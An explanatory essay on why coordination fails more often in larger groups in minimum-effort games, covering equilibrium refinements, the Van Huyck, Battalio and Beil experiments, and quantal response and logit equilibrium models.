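# Why coordination gets harder in larger groups: quantal response and noisy-choice explanations

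## The minimum-effort game and what standard theory cannot explain

In a minimum-effort game, also called a weakest-link game, several people each choose how much effort to make, and each receives the lowest effort in the group minus the cost of their own effort. Economists use it to study coordination problems, in which people's interests do not conflict but they may still fail to reach the outcome they all prefer. Under standard equilibrium theory, the set of possible outcomes is the same for two players as for two hundred. In laboratory experiments, however, fixed pairs have often reached the best outcome, while groups of about fifteen have ended up at the worst.

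Two families of theory try to account for this difference. In the first, called quantal response equilibrium, players choose better options more often than worse ones but sometimes err, and each player takes the others' errors into account. In the second, players begin with different beliefs about one another and learn from what they observe. The question is also relevant outside economics, for example to agreements among several AI developers to hold back, if one developer that carries on is enough to undo the restraint of the rest.

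### The payoff and its equilibria

Suppose that *n* players each choose an effort at the same time, and write eᵢ for the effort of player *i*. In the form that Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, use, player *i* receives

min(e₁, …, eₙ) − c·eᵢ

The effort cost *c* is the cost of one unit of a player's own effort when one unit of the group minimum is worth 1. It lies between 0 and 1, so effort is costly but worth making if everyone makes it.

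Crawford (1998), in *Traditional, Evolutionary, and Adaptive Approaches to Equilibrium Selection*, points out that a faculty meeting has this structure if it cannot start until every member has arrived. Effort is the number of minutes before noon at which a member arrives. Each minute the meeting starts before noon adds 1 to everyone's payoff, and each minute a member arrives before noon subtracts 1/2 from that member's own payoff. If all arrive ten minutes before noon, each gets 10 − 5 = 5. If one member arrives only two minutes before noon, that member gets 2 − 1 = 1 and each of the others gets 2 − 5 = −3. The late member does worse than by arriving with the others, and also wastes most of their effort.

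An older example is the stag hunt in Rousseau's 1755 discussion of the origins of society. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them work at it, but each can catch rabbits alone. In *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991), the lowest effort among the hunters sets the chance of catching the stag, and the rabbits a hunter gives up are the cost of his effort. The same formula describes a team whose output depends on its slowest member.

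A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. To find the equilibria here, suppose everyone chooses the same effort *e*.

- A player who raises effort by *d* leaves the minimum where it was and pays c·d more, and so loses c·d.
- A player who lowers effort by *d* pulls the minimum down by *d* and saves c·d, and so loses (1 − c)·d.

Both losses are positive when *c* is between 0 and 1. Every common effort level is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that any player who deviates alone ends up worse off. This result does not depend on the number of players. Unequal efforts cannot be an equilibrium, because anyone above the minimum could save money by lowering their effort to it.

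When all players choose the same effort *e*, each receives (1 − c)·*e*, which rises with *e*. All players therefore rank the equilibria in the same order, from highest effort to lowest, and have nothing to bargain over. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, no player can profit at the others' expense by shirking.

The game also has equilibria in which players randomize, but these predict the wrong effects of effort cost and group size. Suppose there are two effort levels and each player chooses the higher one with probability *q*. The extra effort raises the group's minimum only if all *n* − 1 others choose it too, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹, so a player is indifferent between the two levels when qⁿ⁻¹ = c, where *c* is the effort cost. A higher effort cost therefore raises the probability of high effort, a result that Goeree and Holt call perverse. Adding players also raises it. With c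 = 1/2, *q* is 50% in a pair and about 95% in a group of fifteen.

### Why refinements do not choose among the equilibria

Many games have multiple Nash equilibria, and game theorists have developed "refinements" to discard the implausible ones. Most of these check whether an equilibrium survives small deviations. Trembling-hand perfection, for example, requires that each player's strategy remain a best choice when the other players make mistakes with very small probability. Properness also requires that mistakes with larger payoff losses be much less likely than mistakes with smaller ones.

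A strict equilibrium passes such tests almost automatically. At a common effort *e*, a player who moves up or down loses a definite amount. If the chance of a mistake by the others is small enough, it changes expected payoffs by less than that amount, so *e* is still the best choice. Crawford shows that every common effort level is perfect and proper for this reason, and that each also meets a more demanding test called strategic stability. These refinements test whether players would stick to an equilibrium they already expect, and were not designed to determine which equilibrium they should expect.

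Adding private information, without also adding errors in players' choices, does not seem to narrow the set of equilibria much either. Asheim and Yoo (2007), in *Coordinating under incomplete information*, studied a minimum-effort game in which each player's type is private and drawn independently of the others'. They found that a smallest and a largest equilibrium still exist, with a range of equilibrium payoffs between them.

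Theories of simple adjustment do no better. A player's best reply is to match the lowest of the others' efforts, and Goeree and Holt observe that this holds for any effort cost below 1. A theory in which players just move toward the best reply to the previous round therefore makes the same prediction whether that cost is low or high.

### Payoff dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory of equilibrium selection does select a single equilibrium. It gives first priority to payoff dominance, the principle that players should choose an equilibrium if it is better for every player than all the others. In a minimum-effort game, that is the equilibrium with the highest effort, for any *n* and any *c* between 0 and 1.

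Selecting the best equilibrium is an appealing principle because that equilibrium gives everyone the best possible outcome, and people can see this without knowing game theory. Crawford calls it "obviously the 'correct' coordinating principle", but explains why it may still fail. Choosing the highest effort makes sense only for a player who thinks *all* the others will probably choose it too. To think so, the player must believe that the principle is obvious to everyone and that everyone thinks it is obvious to everyone else. A player can therefore accept the principle completely and still doubt that fifteen strangers will act on it.

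This doubt is an example of strategic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what the other players will choose even when everyone knows the rules and payoffs. Standard equilibrium analysis leaves it out by assuming that players' expectations already agree before play begins. That assumption may be harmless when a game has only one equilibrium, but when there are many, it removes the difficulty players face in predicting each other's choices.

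### Risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten's second principle, risk dominance, takes some account of this uncertainty. In a two-player, two-action game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where players would lose more by deviating. Goeree and Holt illustrate it with a minimum-effort game in which each player chooses effort 1 or effort 2. Each cell below gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

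| | Player 2 chooses 1 | Player 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses 1** | 1 − c, 1 − c | 1 − c, 1 − 2c |
| **Player 1 chooses 2** | 1 − 2c, 1 − c | 2 − 2c, 2 − 2c |

When both choose 1, a player who moves alone to 2 loses the cost of the extra unit, *c*. When both choose 2, a player who moves alone to 1 loses 1 − *c*. Low effort is therefore risk-dominant when *c* > 1 − *c*, which means *c* > 1/2. High effort is risk-dominant when *c* is below 1/2, and neither is when *c* equals 1/2.

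We can also derive the threshold from a player's beliefs. Effort 2 is the better choice if the other player will choose 2 with probability greater than *c*. A player who has no idea what the other will do, and so puts that probability at one half, should choose 2 when *c* is below 1/2 and 1 when it is above.

Risk dominance thus depends on the effort cost, which is a clear advantage over payoff dominance. But it was built for two players and two actions, and Goeree and Holt report no consensus on how to extend it to more players or more effort levels, although a related tool, the potential function, does extend to them. The two-effort game itself extends easily to more players. In the version in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023), low effort earns 1, and high effort earns 2 − *c* if all opponents also choose it and 1 − *c* otherwise. Both equilibria are still strict with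 any number of players. High effort is still the better choice only if its chance of success is greater than *c*, but success now requires every opponent to choose it.

### The experiments of Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil

The evidence in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) turned this theoretical curiosity into a puzzle. The following account of the design and results relies on Crawford's reanalysis.

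The subjects were undergraduates at Texas A&M University. Each round, they chose a whole number from 1 to 7 and earned $0.20 for each unit of the group minimum, minus $0.10 for each unit of their own choice, plus a fixed $0.60 that prevented losses. Measured in units of the group minimum, the effort cost was 1/2. Each subject earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A subject who chose 7 in a group whose minimum was 1 earned $0.10. Earnings over a typical two-hour session could range from $5.74 to $35.30, a fairly strong incentive for students at the time.

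The subjects could not communicate. They knew the payoff table, and after each round of the large-group game the experimenters announced the minimum. In a few sessions the experimenters announced everyone's choices instead, and this seems to have made little difference.

Each session had 14 to 16 subjects, who went through up to four treatments in order:

- In treatment A the whole session played as one group for ten rounds.
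- Treatment B kept the large group but made effort free, so that choosing 7 could never earn less than any other choice.
- Treatment A′ brought back the original payoffs, again with the large group.
- Treatment C kept those payoffs but divided the same subjects into pairs (and, in one case, a group of three). In some sessions the pairs were fixed, and in others the experimenters drew new random pairs every round.

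| Treatment | Players | Effort cost | First-round choices of 7 | Later behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14–16 | 1/2 | 31% | 72% at effort 1 by round 10 |
| B | 14–16 | 0 | 84% | 96% at effort 7 by round 5 |
| A′ | 14–16 | 1/2 | 25% | 84% at effort 1 within 5 rounds |
| C, random pairs | 2 | 1/2 | 37% | No clear trend |
| C, fixed pairs | 2 | 1/2 | 42% | 90% at effort 7 within 7 rounds |

The large groups did not start out pessimistic. In the first round of treatment A, 33 of the 107 subjects chose 7, 34 chose 5, which Crawford reads as a cautious but still hopeful choice, and only two chose 1. The minimum then fell in 9 of the 13 rounds when it could still fall, and by the tenth round effort 1 was the most common choice in every group. A single subject was alone at the minimum in only 10 of the 70 rounds, so one stubborn person was not usually responsible.

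Treatment B helps to rule out the simplest explanation, that the students did not understand the game. When effort cost nothing, nearly all of them went to 7 and stayed there, so the large group could reach the best outcome when aiming for it carried no risk. That success did not carry over when the cost returned in treatment A′. In the first round, 37% of subjects chose 1, and choices fell to the lowest effort faster than before. Experience with the game had mainly made the subjects more certain that others would choose low effort.

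Fixed pairs did very well, but a player in a fixed pair can choose 7 for a few rounds to show the partner that it is safe to follow, and the subjects seem to have understood this. The large groups also kept the same members from round to round, but one person in a group of fifteen cannot raise the minimum by setting an example while anyone else still chooses the lowest effort.

Random pairing removes most of this teaching motive because partners change every round. Effort in these pairs showed no trend. Subjects at their pair's minimum raised their effort by 1.1 units on average, and those above it lowered theirs by 1.0. The most cautious estimate of the effect of group size is therefore the difference between a collapse in large groups and no trend in random pairs, which is smaller than the difference between 1 and 7 suggested by fixed pairs. The evidence from random pairs is also limited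 to 30 subjects, in what Crawford counts as two trials in his 1998 lecture notes.

Two features of the design affect what can be concluded from comparing pairs with large groups. First, subjects always played in pairs last, after seeing large groups fail twice. This order probably discouraged high effort in the pairs, yet more subjects chose 7 at the start of treatment C than at the start of treatment A′, so it does not seem to explain the pairs' better results. Second, the effort cost was exactly 1/2, where risk dominance favors neither high nor low effort in a pair. The experiments therefore could not show how pairs behave when risk dominance clearly favors one or the other, and later experiments varied the effort cost to fill this gap. Goeree and Holt also consider the parameters for the large groups "rather extreme".

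### The puzzle

Subjects in treatments A, A′ and C used the same payoff table, so a pair and a group of sixteen had the same seven equilibria in which all players choose the same effort, ranked in the same order. For both group sizes, all seven pass the usual refinements and payoff dominance selects effort 7. Yet behavior in the costly-effort game changed with group size.

Harsanyi and Selten's theory does somewhat better without payoff dominance. According to Crawford, it would then predict effort 1 in the large groups, because risk dominance favors low effort when there are many players, and effort 4 in random pairs, where risk dominance is neutral. The large-group prediction matches where those groups ended up but poorly describes how they began, since only 2% of subjects chose effort 1 in the first round of treatment A.

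The original theory, with payoff dominance, has the opposite problem. Its prediction of 7 came within one subject of being the most common first choice in treatment A, so it was not far wrong about what a typical person would do. But payoffs in a minimum-effort game depend on the lowest choice in the group, and in a group of fifteen, a theory that is nearly right about each person can still be badly wrong about that minimum.

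## How small chances of error compound as players are added

A group reaches a high minimum only if every member chooses high effort, so a small chance that each person fails to do so can become a large chance that the group fails. In the two-effort version of the game, high effort always costs an extra *c* but brings an extra 1 only if all *n* − 1 others choose it too. It is therefore the better choice only if the chance that they all do so is greater than *c*.

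### How much error a group can tolerate

Suppose that everyone means to choose high effort, but each player slips and chooses low with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all the others choose high is then (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and high effort pays only if

(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ > c

Rearranging gives the error rate at which high effort stops paying:

p = 1 − c^(1/(n − 1))

The table shows this limit for several group sizes and effort costs.

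| Players | c = 1/4 | c = 1/2 | c = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | 29% | 16% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 14% | 7.4% | 3.1% |
| 15 | 9.4% | 4.8% | 2.0% |

In a pair with an effort cost of 1/2, high effort is still the better choice if the partner fails to choose it almost half the time. In a group of fifteen with the same cost, a failure rate of one in twenty per player is already too high, because the chance that all fourteen others choose high effort is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. For a large group of n players with effort cost c, the highest failure rate at which high effort is worthwhile is close to ln(1/c)/(n − 1), so doubling the number of other players roughly halves it. A lower effort cost raises this limit, but the limit is still lower for fifteen players with a cost of 1/4 than for three players with a cost of 3/4.

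This calculation also shows that the 95% from the equilibrium where players randomize is more useful as a threshold than as a prediction of behavior, where it looked perverse. In a group of fifteen, each member must expect each of the others to be at least 95% reliable before high effort is worthwhile. It makes sense that this threshold rises with the effort cost and the size of the group.

The result depends heavily on assuming that players err independently. If a shared misunderstanding made all players choose low together, the chance that all the others choose high would be 1 − p in a group of any size. Errors that tend to occur together therefore compound more slowly than in the table.

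### Errors that respond to payoffs

So far this section has treated the error rate as fixed, but it should depend on players' incentives. Someone who depends on fourteen strangers has a much weaker reason to choose high effort than someone whose only partner will almost certainly choose it. Low choices should therefore be more common in the large group, and each player should expect this of the others.

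Quantal response equilibrium includes both effects. It starts from an old finding about perception, which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) describe in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*. People asked which of two lights is brighter seldom make mistakes if the difference is large, but they do little better than chance if it is very small. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied the same idea to games, with expected payoffs in place of brightness.

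The most common version uses the logit rule. If high effort has an expected payoff advantage of Δ over low effort, a player chooses it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/μ))

Here μ is the error parameter, which measures the noise in choice. If the two efforts have the same expected payoff, the player chooses each half the time. If high effort's expected payoff is higher by μ, the player chooses it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2μ, 88% of the time. Errors that lose more payoff are therefore rarer. When μ is near 0, the player almost always makes the better choice, and when μ is very large, the player chooses at random. With more than two options, the probability of each is proportional to exp(expected payoff/μ). Many papers use λ = 1/μ instead and call it precision.

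One way to derive the rule is to add a random term to each option's payoff and let the player pick the option with the larger total. If the random terms follow the extreme value distribution, this gives the logit formula exactly. The terms may represent mistakes, such as distraction or miscalculation, or real motives that an outside observer cannot see. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, mention a voter's sense of civic duty, which varies between people and from day to day. If the terms represent motives, nobody makes a mistake, and μ measures how much the observer does not know. The difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a group, because a member who chooses low effort for a good private reason lowers the minimum just as much as one who does so by accident.

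In a game, Δ depends on what the other players do, and they follow the same noisy rule, so the rule alone cannot predict play. McKelvey and Palfrey therefore defined a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses noisily and has correct beliefs about the probabilities of the others' choices. They showed that such an equilibrium always exists. With the logit rule, it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise disappears.

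Quantal response equilibrium relaxes standard theory's assumption that players always choose their best option. Compte (2023) notes that an original reason for studying the theory was that learning to play a best response may be difficult or take a lot of experience. But the theory keeps the assumption that players have correct beliefs about how others play, so they must know exactly how likely everyone else is to make errors. This assumption is more plausible after many rounds of play than in the first one.

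Errors in a quantal response equilibrium stay at a realistic size, rather than becoming vanishingly small as in refinements such as trembling-hand perfection, so they can change which effort level is worth choosing.

### A worked example

Let *q* be the probability that each player chooses high effort. The chance that all the others do so is qⁿ⁻¹, so the advantage of high effort is qⁿ⁻¹ − c. Putting this into the logit rule gives

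q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(qⁿ⁻¹ − c)/μ))

The unknown *q* appears on both sides of the equation, and an equilibrium is any value of *q* that makes the two sides equal. The next table shows the only solution for each group size listed when the effort cost is 0.25 and the error parameter is 0.3.

| Players | Chance that each player chooses high (q) | Chance that the whole group does (qⁿ) | The same chance if q had stayed at 0.896 |
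|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.896 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.500 | 12.5% | 72% |
| 4 | 0.328 | 1.2% | 64% |
| 5 | 0.309 | 0.3% | 58% |

In the three-player solution, each player chooses high effort half the time. The chance that both others do so is then 1/4, which equals the effort cost. High and low effort therefore have the same expected payoff, so the logit rule gives each a probability of one half.

An example with five people shows why *q* falls so far. Each of them starts out choosing high effort as often as a player in a pair does.

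1. The chance that all four others choose high is 64%, while in a pair the chance that the one partner does is 90%. The advantage of high effort therefore drops from 0.65 to 0.39.
2. With an advantage of 0.39, the logit rule gives a *q* of 0.79.
3. If everyone chooses high effort 79% of the time, the chance that four others all do so is only 39%. The advantage falls to 0.14, and *q* to 0.61.
4. At 0.61 that chance is 14%, which is less than the effort cost. High effort now pays worse than low effort, and *q* falls to 0.41.
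5. The next two steps take *q* to 0.32 and 0.31, where it settles.

These steps are a way of solving the equation. They do not predict what happens in each round of a real game, which would require a theory of how people learn.

Larger groups do worse in this example for two reasons. The direct effect is that more people might choose low effort, even if none of them behaves any differently. The last column of the table shows this effect alone. If each player still chose high effort 89.6% of the time, the group's chance of success would fall only from 80% with two players to 58% with five. The rest of the drop, from 58% to 0.3%, comes from the much larger feedback effect, in which players lower their own effort in response to the worse odds.

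The noise also limits how far each player's effort can fall. In a very large group, there is almost no chance that everyone else will choose high, but choosing it costs only 0.25, so with this much noise players still make that mistake about 30% of the time. The group's chance of success has no such lower limit and approaches zero as players are added.

The sharp drop between two and three players depends on the numbers chosen. If μ is 0.28 instead of 0.30, the equation for three players has a second stable solution, in which each player chooses high effort about 81% of the time. A group of three that began with the pair's behavior would then settle at 81% instead of falling to 50%.

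### Two stable equilibria

When there is less noise, the game usually has more than one stable solution. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) graph the two-effort game for two players and for three, with an effort cost of 0.4. Both versions have three quantal response equilibria. Players rarely choose high effort in one, choose it very often in another, and fall in between in the third.

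The middle equilibrium is unstable. If *q* starts slightly above it, the expected payoff from high effort is large enough that players choose high effort with probability greater than *q*, which raises *q* further. If *q* starts slightly below it, the same process lowers *q*. The middle equilibrium therefore separates starting values of *q* that lead to high effort from those that lead to low effort. The table below gives the solutions for the same effort cost with μ set at 0.1.

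| Players | Low equilibrium | Dividing point | High equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.997 |
| 15 | 0.02 | 0.987 | 0.995 |

Adding players barely changes the high equilibrium. Even with fifteen players, a group already there has a 93% chance that every member chooses high effort. But adding players raises the starting level of high effort a group needs to move toward that equilibrium. From a fifty-fifty mix, two players will move toward high effort, while three will move toward low effort. Fifteen players need to start at almost 99% high effort. So for a given amount of noise, a larger group may maintain a good outcome about as well as a small one but be much less able to reach it from a doubtful start.

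With these numbers, this protection ends at seventeen players, where the high equilibrium disappears and only the low one remains. But the limit depends heavily on noise. If μ is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the high equilibrium lasts until the group has about three thousand members. We therefore can't use the logit model to predict whether a group of twenty will fail without some idea of how noisy people's choices are.

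*A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games* (Yi, 1999) states that a game with a finite number of actions and several strict equilibria has more than one logit equilibrium once the noise is low enough. As the noise vanishes, any of the strict equilibria can be the limit, and players' initial beliefs become crucial. Like standard theory, the two-effort model then allows both outcomes without predicting which will occur. With a continuous range of efforts, however, the minimum-effort game has only one logit equilibrium for each level of noise.

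McKelvey and Palfrey proposed choosing among equilibria by starting with completely random play, where there is only one equilibrium, and following that equilibrium as the noise gradually falls. In the two-effort game this path begins at q = 1/2. It can cross that value only if the two efforts pay the same there, so it ends at high effort only if *c* is less than (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. For an effort cost of 0.25, the rule selects high effort in a pair and low effort in any group of four or more. It would suit players who begin by choosing almost at random and become more careful with experience. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's subjects do not fit that description well, since most of those in large groups chose one of the higher efforts in the first round.

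### Whether the theory can be wrong

A theory that explains behavior by adding errors may be able to explain any behavior. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that quantal response equilibrium in its general form "can rationalize any distribution of behavior in any normal form game." This holds even if the errors average zero and are independent across a player's options, provided each option can have its own error distribution. It also holds if all the options share one distribution but their errors can be correlated. A good fit in a single game is therefore little evidence for the theory unless the researcher restricted the errors beforehand.

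*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* gives an example in which errors that average zero lead a player to pick the worse of two options 90% of the time. Option A pays 1 and option B pays 2. The error on B is always zero, while the error on A is +2 nine times in ten and −18 one time in ten. Nine times in ten, A therefore appears to pay 3, and the player picks it over B.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey accept the proof but reply that nobody uses such errors in practice. Applications almost always assume that errors on all options are independent and come from the same distribution. Noise alone then gives neither option an advantage, so players must choose the better one more often. The 2005 paper proposes defining the theory by this property and three others: every option has some chance of being chosen, choice probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, and raising an option's payoff raises its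 probability.

How much these conditions rule out depends on the game. In a group of fifteen with an effort cost of 1/2, high effort is the better choice only if *q* is above 95%. The theory requires players to choose the better action more than half the time, so no equilibrium can have *q* between 50% and 95%. If players in this group kept choosing high effort 80% of the time, with accurate beliefs about one another, the theory would be wrong for any value of μ. In a pair with the same effort cost, no such range is excluded. A researcher could match any rate of high effort by picking the right μ, so the match would not be evidence for the theory. Haile and colleagues likewise note that the logit rule may exclude little in symmetric games with two players and two actions.

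A more demanding test is to estimate μ from one set of data and then use it to predict another. Suppose players in pairs choose high effort 90% of the time when the effort cost is 0.25. Solving the logit equation gives a μ of about 0.3. With μ fixed at that value, the model predicts that players in groups of four will choose high effort about a third of the time, and μ cannot be adjusted if they do not. Goeree and Holt used this kind of test when they estimated μ from two-player games and applied it to three-player games.

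The same logit rule can also predict that larger groups do better. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one person gives something up to help. Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies implies that a larger group is more likely to have no volunteer at all. *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation* shows that enough noise reverses this prediction, since one stray decision to help is enough for the whole group. In an experiment by Franzen that the paper cites, the chance of having no volunteer was 12% in pairs and zero in groups of 21 or more, although individuals in the large groups volunteered less often. Because the structure of the game determines the direction of the group-size effect, it is harder to dismiss the theory as one that could fit any result.

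The evidence that one value of μ carries over from game to game is mixed. Haile and colleagues cite work by Capra and coauthors in which a single error distribution explained how behavior changed with payoffs in the traveler's dilemma, a game in which two players make competing claims. But Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally tested a fixed distribution on auction data and rejected it, and Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across different games. Many other researchers estimated a new μ for each treatment, so their results do little to test whether one value carries over.

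One likely reason is the scale of the payoffs. Under the logit rule, doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving μ, so people should become much more accurate as the stakes rise. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey doubt that this is always true, because a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. In their 2018 paper, they see no general reason to expect a value of μ that fits one experiment to fit another with different subjects and payments. A prediction about group size is therefore most credible when μ is estimated from similar people playing for similar stakes.

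## The logit equilibrium of Anderson, Goeree and Holt

In the two-effort game, low noise usually leaves two stable equilibria, and the logit model alone does not determine which one a group reaches. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, removed this ambiguity by letting players choose any effort in a continuous range. Their game has exactly one logit equilibrium for each level of noise, and effort in that equilibrium falls as the effort cost or the group size rises. As the noise vanishes, nearly all choices are close to the highest effort if the effort cost times the number of players is below 1, and close to the lowest if it is above 1.

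### The equilibrium condition

When effort can take any value in a continuous range, a probability density replaces the separate probabilities for each effort level. F(e) is the probability that a player chooses effort *e* or less, and it rises from 0 at the bottom of the range to 1 at the top. The density f(e) is the slope of F, and it is high where choices are concentrated.

Suppose a player at effort *e* considers adding a very small amount of effort. The addition raises the group minimum only if all *n* − 1 others have chosen more than *e*. Each of them does so with probability 1 − F(e), and they choose independently, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − F(e))ⁿ⁻¹. The extra effort costs *c* per unit whatever the others do. The expected gain per unit of extra effort, which is the marginal payoff, is therefore

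(1 − F(e))ⁿ⁻¹ − c

The logit rule makes the density at each effort proportional to exp(expected payoff/μ). If a small step upward raises the expected payoff, it raises the density by the same amount divided by μ, in percentage terms. Writing f′(e) for the slope of the density gives the equilibrium condition:

μf′(e) = f(e) · ((1 − F(e))ⁿ⁻¹ − c)

- On the left, f′(e) shows whether choices become more or less common as effort rises past *e*. More noise (a higher μ) makes the density flatter for any given payoffs.
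- On the right, the marginal payoff sets the direction. The density rises where extra effort pays and falls where it does not.
- The factor f(e) appears because the logit rule fixes percentage changes in the density. The same marginal payoff produces a larger absolute change where choices are already common.

As in any quantal response equilibrium, the F that determines the marginal payoff must also describe the choices that result.

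The condition also implies that the density has a single peak. The marginal payoff from effort falls steadily from 1 − *c* at the bottom of the range, where all the others are sure to be higher, to −*c* at the top, where none of them can be. The density peaks where this payoff is zero, which is where (1 − F)ⁿ⁻¹ equals *c*. The share of choices below this most common effort is then 1 − c^(1/(n − 1)), the same expression that gave the highest error rate a group could tolerate in the two-effort game. That share is 75% in a pair with an effort cost of 1/4, and less than 5% in a group of fifteen with a cost of 1/2.

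### One equilibrium in place of a continuum

Without noise, every common effort level in the range is a Nash equilibrium. Anderson, Goeree and Holt proved that the game with noise has a unique logit equilibrium, in which all players use the same distribution of efforts.

To see why the equilibrium must be symmetric, suppose that two members of a group, Ann and Ben, had different distributions of effort. Suppose also that, in the lowest stretch of efforts where the distributions differ, Ann is more likely than Ben to choose an effort below any given point. At each point in that stretch, Ben is then more likely than Ann to be above it. Because both face the same other players, extra effort is worth more to Ann, so her density grows relative to Ben's as effort rises. Her density must already have been larger for her cumulative probability to get ahead, so the gap between the two cumulative probabilities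 can only widen. This is impossible because both must equal 1 at the top of the range. The argument relies on all players having the same effort cost and the same error parameter.

For uniqueness, add up the equilibrium condition from the bottom of the range to some effort *e*. This gives

μ(f(e) − f(bottom)) = (1 − (1 − F(e))ⁿ)/n − c·F(e)

Once the density at the lowest effort is known, the density at each higher effort depends only on F at that effort. Since the density is the rate at which F rises, the whole distribution can be traced upward from the bottom. A higher starting density makes F rise faster at every percentile, so F reaches 1 at a lower effort. Some starting densities make F reach 1 below the top of the effort range and others above it. Exactly one makes F reach 1 at the top, and that one gives the equilibrium.

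The continuous game differs from the two-effort game in the size of the smallest possible deviation. If everyone is at high effort in the two-effort game, a player who deviates must lower their effort by a whole unit, which lowers their payoff by 1 − c. When μ is small compared with that loss, deviations are rare and high effort can persist. In the continuous game, a player can lower their effort by a hundredth of a unit and lose almost nothing, so choices remain somewhat scattered at any level of noise. In a sizable group, this scatter means that the lowest effort among the other players is a little below the typical choice. Each player then has a reason to move down toward it, which lowers the minimum again.

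With five players, an effort cost of 0.4 and μ = 0.1, the game with two effort levels has an equilibrium in which each player chooses high effort 99.7% of the time. If players can also choose any effort between those two levels, there is a single equilibrium, in which average effort is about a quarter of the way from low to high.

Uniqueness therefore holds in the continuous model, but not necessarily in games with a few separate effort levels, such as the seven in the 1990 experiments. Yi considers the continuous model a reasonable approximation to those experiments. That seems right if players' errors are often as large as the gap between adjacent effort levels, but with much less noise, the finite game would again have several equilibria.

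### Why effort falls with cost and group size

Anderson, Goeree and Holt showed that efforts decrease "in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance" when the effort cost rises. This means that, for every effort level, the probability of choosing more than that level is no higher after the cost rises. The result is stronger than a fall in average effort because every percentile falls, including the median and the 10th percentile.

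The last equation shows why. Raising *c* lowers its right-hand side at every percentile above the bottom, and by more at higher percentiles. If the starting density did not change, F would rise more slowly than before and would still be below 1 at the top of the range, so the starting density must be higher. The new distribution is denser than the old one at low percentiles and thinner at high ones. Low percentiles therefore lie closer to the bottom of the range and high percentiles lie further from the top, which means that all of them have moved to lower efforts.

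The same reasoning applies to group size. Adding a player multiplies the probability that all the others choose higher effort by 1 − F(e), which is less than 1 except at the lowest effort level. This lowers the marginal payoff just as a higher cost would, and the loss again accumulates as effort rises. Larger groups therefore have lower effort for any positive μ, not only when the noise is small.

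Standard theory does not predict these effects because its predictions depend only on whether a deviation loses money, whereas with noise the size of the loss matters too. In *The Logit Equilibrium*, which covers a broader class of games, Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2002) trace many laboratory results to differences in the size of these losses. When effort is cheap, a player who aims too high loses little and one who aims too low loses a lot, so errors tend to be upward. When effort is expensive, the reverse holds. They also describe a "snowball" effect, in which noise that would hardly change one person's decision shifts the whole distribution of decisions once players respond to one another's errors.

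### The dividing line at cn = 1

Adding up the equilibrium condition over the whole range gives a very simple equation. F is 1 at the top, so

μ(f(top) − f(bottom)) = 1/n − c

The 1/n is the average chance that a player is the lowest in the group, since all *n* players use the same distribution. Only the lowest player can raise the minimum by adding a little effort, so a small increase by a randomly chosen player raises it one time in *n* but always costs *c*. Choices are denser at the top of the range than at the bottom if *c* is below 1/n (equivalently, if cn is below 1), and denser at the bottom if cn is above 1.

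The same number comes from imagining a group bunched around one effort, with a little scatter. At any moment one member is lowest and would gain 1 − c per unit by moving up. Each of the other *n* − 1 would gain *c* per unit by moving down. If every member moves at a speed equal to the gain, the upward and downward movements add up to

(1 − c) − (n − 1)c = 1 − cn

When the effort cost *c* times the group size *n* is above 1, the *n* − 1 members lowering their effort outweigh the one raising it, and effort drifts down across the whole group. In a pair with an effort cost of 1/4, *cn* is only 1/2, so the member raising effort outweighs the one lowering it.

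Now let the noise vanish. The difference between the two end densities is (1/n − c)/μ, which grows without limit as μ approaches 0 unless cn is exactly 1. If nearly all choices gathered at some effort in the interior of the range, the densities at both ends would be close to zero and could not differ by so much. The choices must therefore gather at one end:

- If cn is below 1, they gather at the highest effort.
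- If cn is above 1, they gather at the lowest effort.
- If cn equals 1, the two end densities are equal, and the choices gather at a point 1/n of the way up from the bottom.

The fraction 1/*n* in the last case comes from the tails of the distribution. Suppose the choices gather at a point *m*. Below *m*, the others' efforts are almost certainly higher, so the marginal payoff is close to 1 − *c* and the density grows by a factor of exp((1 − *c*)/μ) per unit of effort. Above *m*, the marginal payoff is close to −*c*, so the density shrinks by a factor of exp(*c*/μ) per unit. For the density to be the same at both ends, (1 − *c*) times the distance from the bottom to *m* must equal *c* times the distance from *m* to the top. So *m* lies a fraction *c* of the way up the range. In this case *c* is 1/*n*, which puts *m* in the middle for a pair.

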